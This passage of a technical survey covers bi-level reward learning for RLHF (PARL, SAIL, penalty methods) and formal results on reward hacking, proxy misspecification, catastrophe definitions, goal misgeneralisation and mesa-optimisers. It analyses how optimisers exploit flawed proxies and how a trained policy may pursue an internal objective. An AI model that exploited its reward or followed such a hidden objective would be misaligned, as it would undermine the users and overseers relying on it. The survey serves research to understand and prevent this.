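dG/dφ = G_φ − V_φθ V_θθ⁻¹ G_θ.

A small example shows what the second term does. A robot chooses a speed θ to maximise its reward V = φθ − θ², where φ is the weight on speed and θ² is a penalty for energy use. An inspector wants a speed of 3, so the outer score is G = −(θ − 3)². Setting V_θ = φ − 2θ to zero gives the robot's best speed, φ/2. The Hessian is −2 and V_θφ is 1, so each extra unit of φ adds half a unit of speed. At φ = 2 the robot moves at speed 1, G_θ is 4 and the hypergradient is 2, so the outer loop should raise φ. An update that held the policy fixed would have a gradient of zero, because φ does not appear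 in G, and the robot would stay too slow. In RLHF, φ does appear directly in the outer score, so the ordinary update still changes the reward but omits the policy's response.

For the preference score, G_θ also has a simple form. It is the expected value of

(log-probability of the person's choice) × (sum of ∇_θ log π(a|s) over the actions in both runs).

The better the reward predicts people's choices between runs, the more likely this term makes those runs. This favours predictable comparisons, but doesn't necessarily improve behaviour.

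The inverse Hessian is the hardest part to compute, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The inner loop also never reaches θ* exactly, so PARL's algorithm takes a fixed number of policy-gradient steps and uses the resulting policy instead. Its convergence proof assumes exact gradients and second derivatives, but in practice the algorithm must estimate them from sampled runs.

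### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, replace the requirement that the policy be optimal with a charge for falling short. Their method adjusts the reward and policy together to minimise

outer loss + λ × (best possible return under φ − return of the current policy under φ).

The bracket is zero when the policy is optimal for the reward, and a large λ heavily penalises any shortfall. They prove how large λ has to be. For instance, if the outer loss always lies between −1 and 1, λ = 200 ensures that the exact solution falls short of the best return by at most 0.01.

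The gradient of this penalty needs only first derivatives. Its φ component is the difference between the reward gradients that the best policy would collect and those that the current policy collects. The algorithm must therefore still train a nearly optimal policy for each new reward, but it never inverts a Hessian. Shen and colleagues give a second penalty that measures the shortfall action by action, using the values of an optimal policy.

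*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that trains two policies. One maximises the return V, and the other maximises V + hG, where G is the outer score and h is a small number. The difference between the two, divided by h, estimates the response term. In the speed example, h = 0.1 gives an estimate of 1.82 and h = 0.01 gives 1.98, close to the exact value of 2.

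A smaller h makes the estimate more accurate but amplifies noise. If sampling adds an error of 0.05 to the measured difference, dividing by h = 0.01 turns it into 5. In November 2026, Gaur and colleagues reduced this problem by evaluating both policies on the same sampled runs, weighted to correct for the difference between the policies. Most of the noise then cancels before the division.

Saxena and colleagues avoid the division by adding an entropy bonus to the inner objective, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The best policy is then the Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value. To find how the policy changes with the reward, the algorithm only needs to estimate how those values change. It can do this in much the same way as it estimates the values themselves, using the gradient of the reward in place of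 the reward. The resulting formula is exact only if the network can represent the Boltzmann policy. Otherwise some error remains however many samples the algorithm uses.

All these methods need the policy to respond smoothly to the reward. Saxena and Aggarwal drop this condition in a setting where the policy must also satisfy a constraint, such as a safety limit. During training, they replace each reward with a random one that has the same average. For example, a reward of 0.3 can become +2 with probability 0.575 and −2 otherwise. Changing φ changes only the odds of each outcome, and standard probability formulas give the effect on the final policy's expected score. The method works even if the best policy is not unique or changes abruptly with the reward.

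### How SAIL turns two levels into one

For language models there is a shortcut. Designers usually add a KL penalty to the inner objective, which charges the model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of a reference model. If an entire answer counts as one action, the inner problem has an exact solution, which Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

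π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so r − β log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward higher by 1, that answer gets a probability of 73% when β = 1 and 88% when β = 0.5.

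Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The policy then determines the reward differences used in the outer score.

SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment), which Mucong Ding and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this substitution to remove the inner loop. It samples pairs of answers from the current model, obtains preferences between them, and adjusts the model so that β log(π/π_ref) predicts those preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula but trains on a fixed set of comparisons. SAIL's answers come from the model it is training, so its objective keeps the dependence that PARL was designed to include.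 Shen and colleagues point out the same connection between their bi-level program and DPO.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Most of the theorems concern stationary points, where the gradient of the outer score is zero. They assume limits on how the policy can respond to the reward in order to guarantee that an algorithm approaches such a point.

PARL assumes that the inner problem has a single best policy, since a tie would leave the outer score without a definite value. It also needs the Hessian of the inner objective to stay invertible, because a flat direction at the maximum would leave the best policy undefined.

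Several theorems also use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For a function f with maximum f*, it requires

½ (size of the gradient of f)² ≥ μ (f* − f)

for some fixed positive μ. In words, the slope can be small only near the top. If μ = 1 and the slope is 0.1, f is within 0.005 of its maximum. The condition rules out lower peaks and plateaus where training could get stuck, but allows several equally good maxima. Saxena and colleagues assume it for the inner objective alone. Gaur and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, assume it for the inner objective combined with a small amount of the outer one.

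Training can stop at a point that is not optimal even when the policy's probabilities change smoothly and never reach zero, and the learner can represent the action values exactly. Gaur and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in their 2026 paper. To see how it can happen, suppose a policy with one parameter, θ, takes the good action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(θ³ − 3θ))). This function is smooth and always positive. It rises to a local peak of 88% at θ = −1, falls to 12% at θ = 1 and then climbs towards 100%. Training that starts to the left of −1 climbs to 88% and stops.

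The 2026 theorem therefore relies on KL regularisation. A KL penalty favours policies near the reference model, and a strong enough one makes the inner objective curve downwards around that model whatever the reward is, so there is a single best response that changes smoothly with φ. The theorem also requires that every trainable direction of the policy has a measurable effect at the start of training and that the learner's value estimator can represent the true values. The proof shows that, with high probability, training stays in the region where these properties hold. The best response is the best policy in a limited neighbourhood of the reference model, and under an additional PL condition it is also the best policy overall.

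### What the theorems prove

The table compares the main results. α is the error that a theorem allows, and in most rows it bounds the average squared gradient. The sample counts omit constants and logarithms.

| Result | Setting | Main conditions | Samples | What the algorithm reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024 | Multi-step tasks | Unique response, PL, invertible Hessian, exact derivatives | No bound | Stationary point |
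| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | Finite states and actions | Regularised inner problem, accurate inner solver | No bound | Stationary point of the penalised objective |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | Continuous states and actions | PL for the combined objective | α⁻³ | Stationary point |
| Wu and colleagues, June 2026 | Answers to prompts | Log-linear policy, strong extra KL penalty | α⁻¹ | Global optimum of a regularised SAIL objective |
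| Saxena and colleagues, July 2026 | Continuous states and actions | PL for the inner objective, locally isolated response | α⁻² | Stationary point, apart from representation errors |
| Gaur and colleagues, November 2026 | Continuous states, finite actions | Strong KL penalty, accurate value estimator | α⁻² | Stationary point for a response near the reference |
| Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026 | Tasks with a constraint | A policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare | α⁻⁸ | Stationary point for the policy that training returns |

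Halving α multiplies the number of samples by 8 at a rate of α⁻³ and by 4 at α⁻². The improvement came from handling noise differently. In the 2025 method, the squared error from using a finite h is about h², and the noise is about 1/(h²n) with n samples per step. Keeping both below α requires h² of about α and n of about α⁻². The outer loop takes about α⁻¹ steps, so the total is about α⁻³ samples. Methods without this trade-off between error and noise need fewer samples. But the November 2026 algorithm needs new preference labels at every step, so the number of labels also grows as α⁻², which is expensive if people supply them rather than a program.

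Letting the policy generate its own data also makes global guarantees harder to prove. Wu, Qian and colleagues train log-linear policies, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, on rankings of several answers. Their loss is convex when the lists of answers are fixed, and the algorithm approaches its global minimum. The loss is no longer convex if the current policy generates the lists, and they prove only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point.

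The June 2026 theorem on SAIL is the exception among these policy-dependent results. Wu and colleagues show that the original SAIL objective is guaranteed to have a single peak only near the starting model, where β times the distance the parameters have moved is less than about 0.174. They add a second penalty, the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the trained model gives little probability to answers that the reference model often gives. If this penalty is strong enough, the objective has a single peak throughout a bounded region of parameters, and gradient steps approach that peak.

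This guarantee applies to log-linear policies, which for a language model roughly means training only the last layer, and to a modified objective rather than the original SAIL objective. Wu and colleagues bound how much lower the modified optimum scores on the original objective, provided that the original optimum lies inside the region. A designer cannot remove this loss just by shrinking the penalty, because the proof requires a penalty strong enough to eliminate the other peaks.

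None of these theorems bounds the distance between the outer score Û and the user's goal U. Gaur and colleagues (2026) state that their result does not require people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the labels came from any fixed rule, such as always favouring the longer run, the algorithm would still converge, but to a reward and policy that suit that rule.

### When predicting choices is the wrong goal

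The preference score can differ from the user's goal even if people answer perfectly. Suppose a robot either cleans a room or hides the dirt, and a person always prefers the clean room. The reward for cleaning is d higher than the reward for hiding the dirt. The inner loop uses a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each action half the time, so the robot cleans with probability p = exp(d)/(1 + exp(d)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, p is also the probability that the person prefers a clean room to hidden dirt.

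Now draw two runs from the policy. With probability 2p(1 − p) they differ, the person picks the clean room, and the outer score gains log p. Otherwise the runs are equally good, the person picks at random, and the score gains log ½. The expected outer score is therefore

2p(1 − p) log p + (1 − 2p(1 − p)) log ½.

The score is −0.693 at p = 50%, rises to −0.540 at about 77%, and falls back to −0.680 at 99%. A bi-level algorithm that solved this problem perfectly would therefore choose a reward under which the robot hides the dirt almost a quarter of the time. If the robot always cleaned, the reward could predict the answer to each comparison no better than chance.

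Ordinary RLHF does better here. It treats the runs as fixed, and the person chooses the clean room whenever they differ, so each fit increases d and the robot cleans more and more reliably. PARL's added response term stops this improvement. SAIL's objective is the same as PARL's in this example. Lowering β raises its optimum, but never above about 82%, and the reverse KL penalty pulls it back towards 50%.

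The problem in this example comes from the choice of outer score, not from bi-level optimisation in general. If the outer score were the share of runs in which the room ends up clean, which PARL's general framework allows, the response term would push the robot towards cleaning. But when the outer score is the predictability of people's answers, a better solution to the program does not necessarily mean better behaviour.

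### What the experiments tested

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on three simulated robot tasks: walking, opening a door and pressing a button. They compared it with PEBBLE, an established method for learning from preferences, and with a version of PEBBLE that also uses unlabelled data. They also trained an agent directly on the true reward. Over five runs per task, PARL came close to this agent's performance and learned faster than both PEBBLE methods, needing up to 63% fewer samples. After 500,000 steps on the door task, PARL's robot opened the door while PEBBLE's was stuck.

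The PARL experiments used simulated teachers instead of people. The researchers write that human preferences would have been ideal but were hard to get. Each teacher compared runs by the task's true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added to imitate people. The researchers measured final performance by the same true reward. The results are good evidence that PARL can recover a known goal from noisy answers about it, but they do not test what happens when the people answering misjudge the behaviour or overlook something they care about.

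Shen and colleagues tested their penalty method in a similar way on three Atari games, with labels that always favoured the clip with the higher game score. Their method scored higher than the original RLHF method on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man. On Seaquest the two scored about the same, though the penalty method was more stable during training.

Later tests suggest that the advantage of the bi-level approach varies. Wu and colleagues compared PEBBLE, SAIL and their modified SAIL on four robot tasks, and measured the gaps relative to the variation between runs. Modified SAIL beat PEBBLE by 0.35 to 0.58 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. On door opening and one walking task, it beat plain SAIL by more than it beat PEBBLE, so plain SAIL may have done no better than PEBBLE there, even though SAIL accounts for the policy's effect on the data.

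They also trained language models and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in each dataset. With a small Qwen model on a safety dataset, the win rate was 26% for DPO, 29% for SAIL and 43% for SAIL with an extra penalty. With an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model on general instructions, the rates were 22%, 23% and 34%. In both tests, adding the penalty helped more than switching from DPO to SAIL. GPT-4 was the only judge, so a model could have raised its win rate by learning to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, whether or not people found them more useful.

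## The case that every outer score is a proxy that optimisation will exploit

Sceptics of reward search expect that a policy can raise any outer score Û without serving the user better, as it can with GPT-4's ratings. Designers can compute Û because it is simpler than the user's goal U, so the two differ somewhere. A stronger optimiser in either loop is better at finding those differences.

### A small average error

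Suppose Û matches U on everything except one kind of behaviour, whose value it overstates by 10. This behaviour appears in each test run with probability 0.001, so it adds only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the average error. A tester who watches 100 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

Suppose also that ordinary behaviour is worth 5 on both measures, while the rare behaviour scores 10 on Û but is worth 0 to the user. An optimiser that maximises Û will always choose the rare behaviour. The average error then rises from 0.01 to 10, and the user's value falls from about 5 to 0. This loss is within the 2ε + δ bound, but a tester can usually measure only the average error, not ε.

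*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. In its simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people give each one a value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from the human ones in at most a fraction β of the states. The agent's values are catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of them drives human value to its minimum. If people give no state a value of 1, catastrophic values can satisfy the training guarantee whenever β allows even one state to differ.

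Their example is a railway junction with two switches and two approaching trains. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes the trains crash. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1.0 is right about three quarters of the settings, and it will choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so the test would have to exclude an error rate of one in a million. The test can be looser if people regard many states as perfect, because catastrophic values must then be wrong about all of those too. In a continuous world, no error rate above zero is strict enough. The proof adds a narrow spike to the human values at the worst state.

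These theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training finds them. Cross and colleagues say the spiked function is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The harm also depends on how far optimisation can shift behaviour. If training can make any behaviour at most ten times as common as it was in the tests, the rare error above contributes at most 0.1. KL penalties and early stopping are meant to limit this shift. Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, agents that choose at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of their actions instead of always taking the top one.

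### Rewards that never disagree

A designer might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard the agent optimises it. The definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* makes this precise. Given an environment and a set of policies, two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. Otherwise they are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true one. Ties do not count as disagreement. Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little use to a designer. In one, a reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. In the other, the rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies identically.

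Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the user. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

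The paper proves that this failure is general. Any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on a set of policies must be equivalent if that set contains an open set. An open set is, roughly, a policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in action probabilities. The set of all policies contains one, as do the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. Restricting the agent to good or nearly predictable policies therefore does not avoid the failure.

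The proof relies on visit counts. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a),

so the return is linear in the visit counts. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward is a direction in which the return rises. If two rewards point in different directions, some step goes up on one and down on the other.

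For instance, suppose the true reward is 1 for each visit to the kitchen or the hall, while the proxy gives 1 for the kitchen and 0.9 for the hall. A policy change that adds 1 visit to the kitchen and removes 1.05 visits to the hall raises the proxy return by 0.055 and lowers the true return by 0.05. If the set of policies is open, a small enough version of this change is always possible. A difference between the two rewards is safe only if it doesn't affect how policies compare. The shaping hints of Ng and colleagues are safe because they shift every policy's return by the same amount.

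A useful proxy can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite, because there are gaps between the policies. The original paper stated that for any true reward and any finite set with at least two different policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line the return changes at a constant rate, so a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or as all equal.

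When the points do not lie on a line, we can gradually turn the true reward until it points the opposite way. This reverses its ranking of the policies, and any two policies must tie before they swap places. The reward at the first tie is the proxy, since it makes two policies equal without reversing any pair. The condition on visit counts ensures that the turn can avoid rewards that tie every policy at once.

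When an outer loop compares a fixed list of trained policies, a simplified score that is safe for that list can exist because the list is finite. But constructing such a score starts from the true reward, which the designer does not have. Each new candidate reward may also add a policy to the list, and a score that was safe for the old list may be unsafe for the longer one.

Even with a perfectly written reward, the problem remains if the outer loop tests policies in a simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves this for cases when the simulated and real returns do not rank policies identically and neither ranks them all equal. In those cases, any set of policies that contains an open set includes a pair that the two returns rank in opposite orders. The return is not linear in the simulator's transition probabilities, so the proof compares gradients. If some small change of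 policy raises the simulated return and lowers the real one, that change produces the pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings are the same. Even a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe approximation in general.

All these results count reversals of any size. In the kitchen and hall example the user loses 0.05, which may not matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator misplaces at most 1% of the probability of what happens next. If the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11 steps, then no policy can beat another by more than 1 unit of return in the simulator and lose to it by more than 1 unit in reality. At γ = 0.99, the same error allows reversals of nearly 50 units, half the highest possible return.

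Hackability also does not depend on what training is likely to find. The definition is symmetric, so a pair of rewards counts as hackable if some elaborate policy has high true return and low proxy return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Nobody needs to worry that training will miss this policy. The paper also reports that Pan and colleagues wrote flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Unhackability would guarantee safety, but hackability is only a reason to test the trained policy before relying on it.

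### Goals with missing features

Predicting that a proxy will cause harm, and not only that it could, requires more assumptions about what the proxy gets wrong. One common fault is that it leaves things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward to a commercial contract, which leaves things out because listing every circumstance is impossible or too expensive. The parties to a contract may expect a court to fill the gaps later, but a training run has no such step.

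Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with L features that the user cares about and a proxy that includes only some of them. The user's goal rises with every feature, and the proxy rises with every feature it includes. A robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to reduce some features to increase others.

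One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The user's goal U is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four features can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting values and a minimum of 0 for each feature.

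| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the user's true goal rise together, until they reach the best possible state for the user. Further optimisation raises the proxy by another 4.1 but lowers the true goal by 5.9. Anyone who compared the two early on would have found them in agreement.

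The loss in this example is limited because no feature can fall below 0. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of U, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings the user to that level or below if some omitted feature can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that the feasible states above any given level of U form a closed and bounded set, so pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or no better than that level.

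An example with two features illustrates both conditions. Let the features x and y satisfy x + y ≤ 0, let the user's goal be U = −exp(−x) − exp(−y), and let the proxy be x alone. At x = y = 0, U is −2. If y can fall to −1, the robot raises x to 1 and U falls to −3.1. If y can fall to −5, the robot raises x to 5 and U falls to −148. Each further unit of x adds less to U, while each further unit lost from y reduces U by more. If U were simply x + y, the robot could trade one feature for the other indefinitely without making the user worse off, and the theorem would not apply.

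Cross and colleagues report an objection by Neth that the model considers only proxies with features missing, whereas a proxy could include every feature and still be cruder than the real goal. Cross and colleagues show that including every feature does not guarantee safety either. If the user places a low value on any state in which no feature can rise without another falling, some proxy that rises with every feature will lead to that state when optimised.

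In the recommendation example, optimising a proxy that includes all four features but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others leaves U at 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 that results from ignoring diversity and well-being. Optimising such a proxy does at least avoid waste, because it never ends in a state where one feature could rise without another falling. The user's remaining loss depends on how bad the worst efficient state is.

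### How much a designer would have to convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. Other rewards depend on the actions themselves, such as a reward for imitating a person. With an outcome-based reward, a designer can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But because the reward depends only on the outcome, it also leaves the agent free to use methods the designer would never have accepted.

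The paper defines a catastrophe by comparing two values. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result when a fully capable agent maximises a reward chosen without that information. Such an agent would skilfully rearrange the world into an arbitrary state.

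The paper focuses on settings where V̄ is near zero and V₀ is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the arbitrary goal produces. By this definition, an agent must be competent to cause a catastrophe, so an ignorant one is safe.

The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy r̂ must carry about the true reward r* if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

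I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

I is the mutual information, measured in bits. For each outcome, consider the average probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried; p is the largest of these probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

A toy case in the paper shows where the two factors come from. One outcome in a thousand is safe and has a reward of 1, while the rest are unsafe and have a reward of 0. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. The environment allows only one group, and the designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which. The agent then picks the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the allowed group.

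For the agent to end up safe half the time, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups. This requires about 4 bits per group, because D(0.5 ‖ 0.001) is 3.98 and the σ̄ term can be dropped in the toy case. The total is about 4 million bits, because the designer has to plan for a million possible situations, even though only one will arise.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get far larger figures for a coding agent whose outcomes are entire histories of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. The theorem is exact, but the conclusion that safe specification is infeasible depends on these rough estimates.

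The bound also rests on two assumptions. The true reward must be independent of what the environment makes attainable, and the rewards of different outcomes must be independent of one another. Under the second assumption, learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether the next one is. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that share a reward, so learning the reward of one outcome gives the reward of its whole cluster. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a given cluster.

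They argue that this chance may be no larger than before, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If that is wrong, the bound can collapse. Suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the factor 1/p falls from a million to 1.6. Much therefore depends on whether people's values generalise across situations that differ in what is possible.

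The same paper proves that a poor proxy can still be useful to a weaker agent. Let P₀ be a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. As long as the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy that carries at most that many bits and a λ at which the agent does better than V₀.

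The gain can be tiny. Suppose P₀ contains two policies, worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy identifies the better one 60% of the time. Shifting the probabilities from 50–50 to 60–40 in favour of the proxy's choice raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.504. The researchers call the result Goldilocks' Law, since too little optimisation pressure gains nothing and too much leads to catastrophe. The theorem establishes that a suitable λ exists for some proxy, but a designer who cannot compute the true value has no direct way to tell when λ has become too large.

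### A revised definition of catastrophe

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later replaced both baselines of their March 2026 paper. They write that the old primordial value was problematic because it depended on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is not obvious. A sceptic of the March argument could have made the same complaint, since the harm done by such an agent was part of what the argument was meant to show.

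The new upper reference point is the baseline value V∅, the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the orthogonal value V⊥, the expected return of a world history drawn from the simplest probability distribution that is independent of the designer's preferences, where "simplest" means described by the shortest computer program. In the building game Minecraft, such a history might be random blocks or empty air where the player had built a city. This would be a disaster for the player, though not as bad as what a malicious agent could build.

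Catastrophe is now a matter of degree. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

The paper computes an orthogonal value of 0 and a baseline value of about 7.8 for a 48-by-48 grid with one place to seek and another to avoid. Of the baseline value, 4.1 comes from the good state people have already put the world in, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that reduced the value to 3.9 would have undone half of this benefit, so its performance would be 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but its η is close to 0. The March definition lets the analyst set the threshold as high as V₀, so a small loss could count as a catastrophe.

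The new scale depends on the programming language used to define simplicity. Marklund and colleagues argue that any common language gives much the same answer, and regard the exceptions as contrived. They also point out that one cannot tell whether the resulting policy helps or harms just from knowing that two rewards are hackable. The new paper gives a definition but does not restate the March bound in terms of it, so it is still unknown how much information a designer needs to avoid a given η.

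### When the outer loop can revise the proxy

The March theorem applies to a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about the environment. An outer loop can instead train a policy, see what the policy does and change the reward. In the toy case, a single training run could reveal which of the million groups the environment allows. The designer would then need about 10 bits to identify one safe outcome in that group. Marklund and colleagues themselves propose continual updating as a way to reduce the risk without limiting capability, and leave the conditions under which it works to future research.

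Revising the reward is not enough to avoid the theorem if the score stays the same. Suppose a program tries a million rewards and keeps the one whose policy has the highest Û, where Û is a formula written in advance. The rewards change, but all the information about the user's goal still comes from Û. With a capable inner loop and a rich enough set of rewards, the procedure amounts to maximising Û, and the theorem applies to Û as the fixed proxy. The theorem stops applying only if new information about the user's goal enters during the search, for example because a person looks at each policy and objects to something the formula left out.

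Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such corrections can work in their model. They define the sensitivity of a feature as the gain in U from a small increase in that feature, divided by the resources the increase uses. At each update, the person writes a proxy from the features with the highest sensitivities. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of a feature with value s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one to start with. When all four features reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1. The person should then stop the robot, which in this example leaves the user in the best possible state.

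The guarantee requires the robot to be efficient, meaning it never sacrifices an omitted feature without a matching gain in the proxy. Without this condition, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the robot off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react.

Another remedy in the same paper is to hold every omitted feature constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, and combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible state. But the robot would have to know which features to leave alone, including those that nobody has listed.

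Both remedies assume that someone can observe the omitted features. In the recommendation example, the designers left out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure. Whoever updates the proxy has to notice that well-being is falling, and by how much, before pursuing more revenue does more harm than good.

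## The case that a policy trained on a good reward may pursue something else

Even if the reward is correct in every situation, training applies it only in the situations the policy encounters during training. Researchers who hold this view worry less about errors in the score than about η, the change in a policy's value between test and use.

### Two policies with the same score

Suppose a cleaning robot trains only in homes where the bin is in the kitchen corner. The reward is 1 if the dirt ends up in the bin and 0 otherwise, which exactly matches the user's goal. One policy carries dirt to the bin, and another carries it to the corner. In deployment, 90% of homes have the bin somewhere else.

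| Policy | Bin in the corner | Bin elsewhere | Average in training | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries dirt to the bin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carries dirt to the corner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both policies earn the highest possible return in training, so the inner loop may produce either one. Both also get the same outer score, because the outer loop computes it from behaviour in the training homes.

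Adjusting the reward doesn't break the tie between the bin and the corner. Suppose the outer loop can add a bonus for approaching the bin, the corner, or any mixture of the two. Every mixture gives the same reward in the training homes, so the hypergradient for shifting weight from the corner to the bin is zero.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Training may find either one, depending on what that kind of network learns most easily and on chance.

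A simplified model by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, illustrates how training can break such a tie. A system follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and training adjusts a parameter behind each probability at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the policy's average training reward and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Say the robot starts with probability 0.3 on the corner policy, 0.2 on the bin policy and 0.5 on a useless policy that earns 0. Then r̄ is 0.5, and the parameters for the corner and the bin rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. The useless policy dies out, but the corner policy's lead over the bin policy keeps growing, although the two earn the same reward.

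### A possible third optimiser inside the policy

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider what happens if the trained policy is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap holds water in because a person searched for a good design, but the cap itself doesn't search. Many neural networks don't search either, but training could produce one that compares possible plans and picks the best by some internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, which selects networks by the base objective.

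These names do not line up with the two loops in the way one might expect:

| Term | Counterpart in the bi-level program |
|---|---|
| Meta-optimiser, which tunes a base optimiser | Roughly, the outer loop |
| Base optimiser | The inner loop |
| Base objective | The return under the current reward |
| Mesa-optimiser | The trained policy, if it runs a search of its own |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion in the policy's own search, which has no symbol in the program |

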